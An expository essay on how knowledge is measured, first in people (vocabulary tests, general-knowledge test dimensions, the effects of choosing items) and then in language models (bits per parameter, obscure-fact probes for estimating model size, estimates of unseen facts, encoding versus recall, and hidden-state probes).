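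A tester who opens the dictionary anywhere and puts a finger on the page will pick too many words with long entries, which tend to be common words. Suppose that 10,000 of the entries are for common words and take up five lines each, and the other 50,000 take up one line each. If the student knows all the common words and 22% of the others, she knows 21,000 words. But half the lines in the dictionary belong to common words, so a tester who picks lines at random will find that she knows 61% of the sample and estimate that she knows 36,600 words.

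Even with a correctly drawn sample, the estimated total depends on the dictionary. If a larger dictionary has the same 60,000 entries plus 140,000 rarer ones, and the student knows 5% of the additions, her total rises from 21,000 to 28,000 and her share falls from 35% to 14%, although she hasn't learned any new words. A tester who reported only the share would conclude that she knew less than half as much as before.

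The total also depends on what counts as a word. If "happy", "happily" and "unhappy" count as one word family, and the student knows an average of one and a half entries per family, her 21,000 entries make up 14,000 families. Published figures vary in much the same way. Mollica and Piantadosi cite estimates that people learn 20,000 to 80,000 separate word forms, and that a typical college student knows 12,000 to 17,000 word families, although another study put the number of families at more than twice that. One linguist estimated that adults also understand about 25,000 idioms, which most vocabulary studies leave out.

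Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as knowing a word. Someone may know that an accordion is a musical instrument with bellows but be unsure whether a concertina is one too. She would pass a test that involved picking an accordion out of four pictures, but might fail one that required a definition.

The method is still useful despite these decisions. A tester can compare two people who take the same test, and others can check the result if the tester names the dictionary and the rules. For general knowledge, the tester has to make similar decisions without a dictionary.

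### How many kinds of general knowledge are there?

Psychologists count factual knowledge and vocabulary as part of crystallized intelligence, the abilities that people acquire through learning and experience. They contrast it with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Raymond Cattell, who established the distinction, held that people build crystallized intelligence partly by using their fluid intelligence.

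If general knowledge were a single quantity, people who knew more about chemistry would also tend to know more about art and politics, and scores would not correlate more strongly within some groups of subjects than within others. Researchers test this by looking for dimensions, which are groups of subjects whose scores rise and fall together. Before 2019, they had proposed separate models with one dimension, three dimensions (science, humanities and civics), and six dimensions under a general factor.

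Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm (2019), in *On the dimensionality of crystallized intelligence*, suspected that these disagreements came from the tests. Most earlier studies had given a single narrow set of questions to one particular group. Steger and her colleagues wrote 4,050 questions on 34 subjects and used a smartphone app to give random selections of them to 1,117 people of varied age and ability. They scored each person separately in each subject, then summarised the 34 scores with one dimension, then two, then more, using a method related to factor analysis (a statistical search for what sets of scores have in common).

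Steger and colleagues found no single correct number of dimensions of knowledge. They concluded that the number depends heavily on which questions researchers ask and whom they ask. With different numbers of dimensions, their results matched different earlier models. A researcher could use a few dimensions for a broad summary and divide them further for more detail.

According to *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Rusche and Ziegler, 2023), the same study showed that testing a broader range of subjects reveals more dimensions. This is probably because a dimension shows up only if the test includes several subjects that belong to it. If film is the only everyday subject on a test that otherwise covers school subjects, a person's unusually high film score looks like a quirk. Once the test also covers television, pop music and sport, people who do well in all four stand out as a group.

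But adding subjects to a test can rearrange the dimensions of knowledge without increasing their number. Rusche and Ziegler describe an American test of 20 mostly academic subjects that produced four dimensions: humanities, civics, science and mechanical knowledge. A British researcher who included film and sport found two, academic and popular knowledge.

The group a single subject belongs to can change as well. Rusche and Ziegler expected medicine to belong with science on their German test, but it fitted better with the humanities. They had already dropped biology because its questions fitted their statistical model poorly, which left physics, chemistry and mathematics as the only sciences. They point out that medicine might have had more in common with a life science.

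### Changing the result by changing the items

The choice of questions can also decide which group appears to know more. Studies of factual knowledge often find that men score higher than women overall, although women do better in health-related subjects such as medicine and ageing, while men do better in subjects such as physics and engineering. In *The influence of item sampling on sex differences in knowledge tests* (2016), Schroeders, Wilhelm and Olaru tested how far they could change the difference by choosing the questions.

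Schroeders and colleagues used the answers of 3,306 German pupils to the 64 knowledge questions of an established intelligence test, covering science, humanities and social studies. One of their methods was an algorithm modelled on how ants find food by following the scent other ants leave on good paths. The algorithm tries many selections of questions and makes questions from the better selections more likely to be picked again. The researchers had it aim for a chosen sex difference in scores while keeping the test reliable and consistent with their statistical model. The difference between boys and girls varied considerably with the questions selected.

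An invented example shows how selecting questions from a pool of 64 can change which group leads. Suppose that boys lead by 12 percentage points on 20 of the questions, girls lead by 8 points on another 20, and neither leads on the remaining 24. Boys then lead by 1.25 points on the whole pool. On a test made of the 20 questions that favour boys and 10 neutral ones, boys lead by 8 points. If the 20 questions that favour girls replace those that favour boys, girls lead by 5.3 points.

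An examiner with no interest in sex differences still has to choose some questions, and the usual checks would not necessarily reveal a lopsided choice. Boys and girls may really differ in what they know about particular subjects, but their total scores depend on the mix of questions, as they did in the quizzes on sport and history.

Even within one subject, a question may be hard because few people have ever come across the answer. *What makes domain knowledge difficult?* took 99 questions about politics that 250 German pupils had answered, and compared their difficulty with how often their words occur in everyday and academic language. Everyday frequency helped explain which questions were difficult. Academic frequency alone did not, but the two together explained a considerable amount of the variation in difficulty. The easiest questions tended to contain words that were common in both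 kinds of language, especially everyday language. Common words also make a question easier to read, so the result doesn't prove that exposure to the facts was the cause.

What a person comes across also depends on the life she has led. Someone who grew up in a port may be able to answer several questions about ships that a better-read person from the mountains cannot. Altgassen, Lüder and colleagues (2022), in *The association between declarative knowledge and biography*, planned a study to test this idea, with questions on 22 subjects and a matching set of questions about the participants' lives. They reasoned that if biography affects the answers, the choice of questions matters more than the usual statistical models assume. Those models take a person's ability into account, then treat her luck on one question as unrelated to her luck on the next. A test with five questions about ships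 would break that assumption for the person from the port, and its margin of error would be too small.

### What is left of general knowledge?

Most test-builders respond to these findings by planning tests that cover many subjects. Rusche and Ziegler wrote 209 questions in 19 categories, combining school subjects with everyday ones such as film and sport, and gave them to 1,450 people in Germany. Four psychologists checked whether the questions suited German culture and people of different ages. Participants wrote their own answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely than with multiple choice.

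The scores supported a general dimension with humanities, civics and science below it, though the links between individual subjects were weak. Half the correlations between pairs of categories were below 0.19. The strongest was 0.52, between physics and chemistry, and there was almost none between chemistry and modern literature. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that, of two people, the one who scores higher in one subject has about a 56% chance of scoring higher in the other. Each participant answered only three questions per category, so the links between people's actual knowledge of these subjects are probably stronger than the links between their scores.

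Weak correlations can still produce a dependable total, because a person's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out over many subjects. If the typical correlation between two subjects is r, then a total over k subjects should correlate with a total over k other subjects of the same kind by

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.19, this correlation is 0.48 for four subjects, 0.79 for 16 and 0.89 for 34. Two broad tests written by different people should therefore rank the same candidates in roughly the same order, even if the tests share no subjects. This is the best argument for still talking about general knowledge, but it assumes that the subjects are of the same kind. Totals over two different sets of school subjects may agree closely with each other but much less closely with a total over hobbies, crafts and popular music.

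Planning does not remove the effect of selection either. Rusche and Ziegler dropped three categories and 72 of the 209 questions, mostly because they fitted the statistical models poorly. Dropping them makes it easier to find the expected structure, and Rusche and Ziegler acknowledge that it may have narrowed what the test covers. The general dimension was also hard to tell apart from civics. To get a usable result, they had to set the link between the two to 1, while the link with science was only about 0.55.

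The test's mix of subjects also affected comparisons between groups. The participants included 415 members of Mensa, a society for people with an IQ of at least 130. They scored higher than the others on general knowledge overall and in civics, and their lead was largest in science. The two groups did not differ significantly in the humanities, which supplied nine of the final 16 categories.

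## How much does a language model know?

Researchers can choose every fact a language model sees in training and later ask it the same question 30,000 times, neither of which they could do with a person. This gives them far more control than Landauer had, but their estimates still depend on what they decide to count.

### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of made-up people. A program randomly chose each person's name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, then wrote the biographies from these details. Because the details are random, a model can't work out one from another and has to store them all.

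Leaving the name aside, the information in a biography depends on how many different biographies the program could have written. With 2 genders, 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, so identifying one takes 47.6 bits. If the program draws a million people from its 160 million possible names, each name adds about 7.3 bits, so the million biographies contain about 55 million bits.

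Allen-Zhu and Li then used each model's probabilities to work out how many of the bits it had learned. A model that has to guess among 200 birth cities lacks log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. If training raises the probability of the right city to one half, the model still lacks 1 bit, so it has learned the other 6.6. Among models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best learned at least 2 bits per parameter, and none learned more than 2.3. A model with about 30 million parameters should therefore be able to learn the million biographies almost perfectly.

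In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used strings of random symbols instead. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048. Each symbol carried 11 bits, so a string contained 704. They measured how much of a string a model had stored by how many bits its predictions would save in compressing it. If a string can be compressed to 200 bits using the predictions, the model has stored the other 504. The models stored small sets of strings completely, but as the sets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

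Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 may exist because the models that learned biographies also had to learn how to write sentences, which did not count towards their totals. But when *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-string procedure with another family of small models, it got about 0.78 instead of 3.6.

The result also depends on which parameters the researcher counts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, these models held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Most of the parameters were in a table that gives each name its own row of numbers. For the largest set, 49,920 facts or about 700,000 bits, the model had roughly 321,000 parameters, or about 2.2 bits per parameter, but only 4,617 of them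 were outside the table. Dividing by those alone would give about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a parameter can physically hold.

### Why capacity is not a count of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that, under good conditions, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. How much a particular model has actually stored depends on its training.

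In their experiments, models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and the useful facts still appeared 100 times, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. If the same ratios hold for a model with 7 billion parameters, it could store about 294 million of the invented biographies after 1,000 appearances each, 147 million after 100, and 7 million after 100 with the junk included (ignoring the names). When the useful text had a special marker in front of it, the junk only halved the amount of useful information stored.

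A model also needs its parameters for other things, such as grammar and arithmetic. Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text as well as random strings. Once the web text exceeded what a model could memorise, the model began to store less about individual passages and predict unseen text better. They point out that a model may give the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ because it has memorised the number or because it can do the multiplication.

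Even if we knew how many bits of a model's capacity were used to store facts, we would not know how many facts it stored. In the invented biographies, a gender takes 1 bit and a birth date takes 16, so a billion bits could store the genders of a billion people or the birth dates of about 62 million.

### Testing models on obscure facts

Outsiders usually don't know a commercial model's training text or number of parameters. They can still ask it about more and more obscure facts and see at what point it stops answering correctly. Li (2026) put together 1,400 questions for this purpose in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. (This is not the Li who worked on the biographies.) Many ask for facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

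Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six reference models, from the smallest, with 500 million parameters, to the strongest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first tier contains questions that the smallest model can answer. The second contains those that the second model can answer but the first can't, and so on up to the seventh tier, which none of the six can answer. He later removed 89 questions with problems such as a researcher's name that several people share. A model's score is the average of its percentages in the seven tiers, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

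He compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

A model with ten times the storage scores only 16 points higher, probably because there are far more obscure facts than famous ones. Suppose the first tier stands for 1,000 facts, the second for 10,000, and so on up to a billion in the seventh. A model that knows everything in the first four tiers and nothing else scores 57% and knows about 1.1 million facts. A model that also knows everything in the fifth tier scores 71% and knows about 11 million. It knows ten times as much but scores only 14 points higher, and it still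 knows only 1% of all the facts the seven tiers stand for.

Some abilities have improved much faster than model size alone would explain. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that require reasoning, Li found that scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. To see whether factual recall had improved too, he compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. On his own questions, the gain at a given size was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Developers seem to have found ways to get better reasoning, but not more facts, out of the same number of parameters.

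The line can also be used in reverse to estimate a model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. But models of the same size can score quite differently, so the 90% prediction interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

### How well do these results hold up?

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, re-analysed an earlier version of the study, which took points off for wrong answers and estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. They found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they have little confidence in that figure either.

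Li replied with estimates for GPT-5.5 under various scoring rules and choices of comparison models. They ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". Two of the rules fit the open-weight models about equally well, with R² values of 0.908 and 0.878, but put GPT-5.5 at 7.6 and 3.1 trillion, so fit alone doesn't show which estimate to believe. Few open-weight models are close to that large, so small changes in the slope of the fitted line change the estimate a lot.

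Sturb and LawrenceC still found the other main results after allowing for differences between developers. Scores rose with the logarithm of model size, and models of a given size had not improved over time.

Refusals are a more serious problem for comparisons between individual models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the line, that drop corresponds to a model about 22 times smaller. But the newer model refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Li thinks it plausible that the newer model still holds most of the facts, though he cannot prove it from the scores. He therefore treats the size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

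How the questions were chosen also contributes to the result. If a larger, stronger reference model missed a question that a smaller one had answered, Li dropped it as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidate questions. Some may well have been ambiguous, but others may have been about facts that the smaller model happened to have learned and the larger one hadn't.

Suppose a small model can answer 300 of 1,000 questions and a larger one can answer 350, and both can answer 200 of the same questions. The larger model leads by 5 percentage points. If the researcher drops the 100 questions that only the small model can answer, the scores become 200 and 350 out of 900, and the lead grows to almost 17 points. The larger model then also appears to know everything the smaller one knows.

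The filter used only six reference models, so it doesn't guarantee that the other models will fall in order of size. To check that no single model was responsible for the fit, Li left out each of the 93 in turn and recalculated the line, and the result barely changed. But this check used the same filtered questions, so it doesn't remove the filter's effect. Putting the dropped questions back would be a better check. AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, offers the individual answers of 170 models, which others could at least use to see how often small models beat large ones on particular questions.

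In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They then used software to check whether the works existed and whether the details were right. Every model got the same 24 requests, so the researchers couldn't drop facts that the larger models missed. The quality of the references still rose with the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.794 for 16 models that use all their parameters for every word and 0.712 for a wider group of 28. The relationship between size and recall therefore doesn't depend on Li's filter, although the filter may have made it look stronger. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) also found a relationship between size and models' memory of well-known texts.

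Factors other than size also matter. Smith and colleagues found that models in Meta's Llama family did better than expected for their size, while those in Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families did worse. The topic also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a subject with very few publications. A much smaller model, a Llama with a billion parameters, produced nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different dates.

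Models may also know one thing about a famous subject but not another. On Li's questions about the most prominent places and institutions, the average success rate was 73% when the answer was a name but 47% when it was a founding or opening year. He suggests that people often mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened.

### Estimating what a model has not yet said

A test only covers facts that someone thought to ask about. Researchers can also ask the model to list what it knows, but the lists soon fill up with repeats, and it is hard to tell how much is missing. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used similar reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down.

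The things that have turned up only once or twice provide the evidence. Suppose that a model has named 300 different theorems, 100 of them once and 50 of them twice. A formula due to the statistician Anne Chao squares the number seen once and divides by double the number seen twice. This gives

100²/(2 × 50) = 100,

so we should expect at least 100 theorems that have not appeared yet, and at least 400 in total.

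To see why, suppose that every theorem is equally likely to come up, that appearances are independent, and that each theorem appears λ times on average. Then the number of theorems seen once will be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice will be about λ/2 times the number seen once. Here the number seen twice is half the number seen once, so λ is 1, and the number never seen equals the number seen once, which is 100.

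Some real theorems are more likely to come up than others. If all were equally likely, only about 22 would have appeared three times or more, but 150 did. Theorems that have never appeared tend to be rarer than those that have appeared once, so there are probably more unseen theorems than the calculation suggests, which is why the formula gives a lower bound.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to nine models. They asked each one 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical websites and merged different names for the same theorem, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem". They then used the number of theorems that had appeared once, twice and so on to estimate how many new ones would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

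They did not use Chao's formula. The classical estimate for t times as many further answers is n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …, where n₁ is the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. With t = 100, n₂ is multiplied by 10,000 and n₃ by a million, so tiny accidents in the counts would swamp the result. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that gives the later terms much less weight. These are the results for seven of the models:

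| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Estimated total including lemmas, laws, formulas etc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 2,640 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 203 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 293 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 478 |

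GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider the estimated ranking more plausible because GPT-4o had more training data.

Other results in the table are hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and the original version of the obscure-fact test estimated its size at 589 billion, so it seems to recall about as much as expected for its size. Yet here it appears to know less than a fifth as many theorems as a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its estimated total also falls when lemmas, laws and formulas are counted along with theorems, which cannot be right because the wider category includes all the theorems. The estimate for Gemini 1.5 Flash falls in the same way.

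The method probably measures how varied a model's answers are as much as how much it knows. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked the models 1,000 times to invent a job they might find appealing. The small Llama model came up with 770 different jobs and DeepSeek-V3 with seven. A model that gives nearly the same list of theorems every time will seem to know few, even if it could state hundreds of others when asked about them by name. Clearer instructions and more random word choice both raised the estimates, although neither changes what is stored in the model's parameters.

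Li and colleagues tested their estimator by hiding between half and three-quarters of the answers and using the rest to predict how many new theorems the hidden answers would contain. Their predictions came close to the true number. But this only tests predictions for up to three times as many further answers, while the totals in the table are for 100 times as many. The test also shows only that they can predict what the model will say in reply to the same request.

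Asking a model follow-up questions about its answers brings out more than repeating the same question. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about everything it had mentioned, and so on. They stopped after ten rounds with 101 million statements about 2.9 million subjects. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same method to collect about 100 million statements from the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

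The two models may know different amounts despite their similar totals, because a crawl that stops early leaves out whatever it has not reached. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for crawling any model, describes the result as a lower bound on what a model holds, since different wording can bring out different facts. Some of the statements are also false, so the model knows fewer things than it asserts.

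### Comparing a person with a model

At 2 bits per parameter, Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for a human lifetime would fit into 500 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The smallest reference model in Li's study is this size. It can answer the questions in the first tier and, because of how Li sorted them, none in the higher tiers.

The figure of 500 million depends heavily on both estimates. It would be about 280 million at 3.6 bits per parameter and almost 1.3 billion at 0.78 bits. If Landauer's total is ten times too small, as one of his critics thinks, the figure would be 5 billion at 2 bits per parameter.

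More importantly, Landauer estimated how much people have retained, while 2 bits per parameter is how much a model can hold after training designed to fill it with facts. A model with 500 million parameters may use much of its capacity for grammar, or its training data may have included most facts too rarely for it to store them well. To compare capacities, we would have to use the estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain, which correspond to 5 trillion to 500 trillion parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

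An equal number of bits would not mean equal knowledge, either. A person's billion bits include faces, tunes, the layout of every house she has lived in and what her friends said last week. A model's bits come from its training text and may include the birthdays of millions of strangers.

We could ask a person and a language model the same questions, but the result would depend on which questions we chose. A large model would probably beat almost any person on the years museums were founded, but it would do badly on who sat next to that person at school.

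## Does a wrong answer show that something is not known?

A woman who can't think of an actor's name may recognise it as soon as a friend says it. Psychologists call this the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people feel sure they know a word but cannot produce it. Thinking about related things, such as the films the actor was in, often brings the name back. She would be scored as not knowing the name on a quiz that gave her ten seconds to recall it, but probably as knowing it if the quiz offered four names to choose from.

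A language model, like a person, could give a wrong answer either because it has not stored the fact or because it cannot produce the fact when asked. Researchers call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of recall.

### What counts as knowing a fact

The simplest test counts a fact as known if the model answers a single question correctly, but a model's answers are partly random and can depend on the wording. In 2023, researchers at Megagon Labs showed that slight changes to a prompt could change a model's predictions even when the meaning stayed the same. They proposed that a model knows a fact if adding the fact to the prompt leaves the model's uncertainty about the answer unchanged. A model that was already certain of a wrong answer would also pass that test, so they used a second measure to compare the probabilities of particular answers before and after adding the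 fact.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define encoding and knowledge separately. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. Each fact has ten questions:

- **Two test encoding.** Both give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to Paterson's name. One asks it to continue the text, and the other asks who the bassist was.
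- **Four test recall without that text.** Two ask for the bassist, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language. The other two name Paterson and ask for the band.
- **Four are multiple-choice versions** of the recall questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four recall questions. A model that nearly always names Paterson when asked for the bassist, but names the band in only three of eight answers, has encoded the fact without knowing it. An ordinary benchmark that asked only for the bassist would count the fact as known.

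### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without reasoning, the text that many models write out before they give an answer. They sorted the facts into five profiles. These are the percentages for five of the models:

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded, but known with reasoning | Neither encoded nor known |
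|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without reasoning, however, Gemini failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, each model recalled more than half of these facts. The share was between 40% and 65% for all the models trained to reason.

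On these definitions, a wrong answer from GPT-5 is weak evidence that it has not encoded the fact. GPT-5 had failed to encode only about one in eight of the facts it could not recall directly. The smallest Gemma model had failed to encode 86% of such facts, so its wrong answers usually did mean that the fact was missing.

Recall also depended on how well known the subject was. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

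In the Gemma family, increasing model size seems to have improved both encoding and recall, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves encoding but not necessarily recall. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. The share of all facts that were encoded but not recalled also rose, from 13% to 32%, as the models grew, but the larger models had encoded many more facts, so there were more for them to fail to recall.

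### How much depends on the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, and as known only if it passes all of four others. The share of facts encoded would therefore be higher than the share known even if all six questions were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each question for 90% of the facts, and passing one question makes it no more likely to pass another. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. These figures are close to GPT-5's, although the example does not assume that recall is harder than encoding.

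The example exaggerates the effect, since a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. But GPT-5's results show how much the rule matters. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92% of them (82.9 + 74 − 65). If the definition of knowledge required only one direction, most of the gap between encoding and recall would disappear.

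Whether to use 65% or 92% depends on what the figure is for. Most people would say that a fan who can name the band's bassist knows who he is, even if his name alone would not remind her of the band. The stricter figure, 65%, is more useful to a company that wants a model to answer questions however customers ask them.

Calderon and colleagues varied the pass mark for each question. Even when a model had to get over 99% of its answers right, the strongest models still counted as having encoded nearly all the facts, and failures of recall became more important. But they did not vary the rules about passing either question or all four.

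The encoding questions also typically include about 100 words of the original article, and a model might work out a name from that text without having stored the fact. To make this less likely, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess and turned reasoning off. They note that their results may not apply outside Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in the training text. A wrong answer about something that appeared on a single obscure web page is much more likely to mean that the model never stored it.

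### Facts in reverse

A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but unable to name the famous band that played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. One proposed explanation is that models learn by predicting the next word, so a text that mentions the band before the club trains the model to recall the club from the band, but not the reverse.

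Calderon and colleagues found that almost every model did worse on the reverse questions than on the direct ones when it had to produce the answer itself. With multiple choice, the reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

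However, a model could pass the multiple-choice test with a connection that works in only one direction. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from each band and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk. Similarly, a student who can translate French into English, but not English into French, could find the French for "owl" in a list of four words by translating each one. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but they don't show that the stored form works in both directions.

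### Why reasoning helps

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12 percentage points on the direct questions and by 19 on the reverse questions, cutting the gap between them from 9 points to 2. This is surprising, because naming a band's bassist doesn't take several steps of logic.

With reasoning, the models trained to reason became more consistently right. More varied answers would not have this effect, though they would make it more likely that one answer was right by luck. (The Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became less consistent.) The models could also have worked out the answers from other facts. Calderon and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because reasoning recovered less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. That comparison isn't decisive, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to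 work it out.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning helped models recall simple facts that were otherwise practically unreachable. Writing down related facts may help a model produce the answer, much as thinking of an actor's films can help a person remember his name. If the model makes up some of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

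*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default, their reasoning does not produce their best recall. A model that answers wrongly after reasoning may therefore still know the answer but have failed to recall it.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for knowledge inside the model instead of changing the question. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states and uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from the hidden states, such as whether an answer is right.

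*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to measure what it calls hidden knowledge. It takes a list of right and wrong answers to a question, pairs each right answer with each wrong one, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score may come from a probe or from the model's output probabilities. The model has hidden knowledge if a probe ranks the answers better than any score based on the output.

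For example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of the model giving each answer ranked the right one higher in three of the eight pairs. The probability of the model calling an answer correct when asked to check it did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

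The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, book authors, musicians' record labels and product makers. The researchers collected 1,000 random answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on separate questions. It beat the best output score for every model and question type, by an average of 40%, which would raise a score from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

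For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also assigned the right answer a probability below 1%.

An answer can rank first even when confidence in it is low. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" 8%, barely ahead of "BMW Group" at 6.5%. This counts as perfect knowledge under the ranking definition, but a person that unsure would probably say she was guessing.

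### Is a signal in the hidden states knowledge?

A probe may find information that the model never uses, just as a botanist can read a tree's age from its rings even though the tree doesn't know how old it is. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as a well-established limitation of probes, which show that information is available but not that it affects what the model does.

A related objection is that the information may not be very hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a model with 600 million parameters 1,200 logic problems, half of which had a valid conclusion. The model answered "yes" to all of them, so it was right half the time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, a probe would rank the valid one higher 96% of the time, but the model's own output probabilities would do so 89% of the time.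 The model tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid, but the probability was always high enough that it answered "yes" either way.

Raising the threshold for a "yes" increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, and letting the model reason raised its accuracy to 90%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to less than one percentage point.

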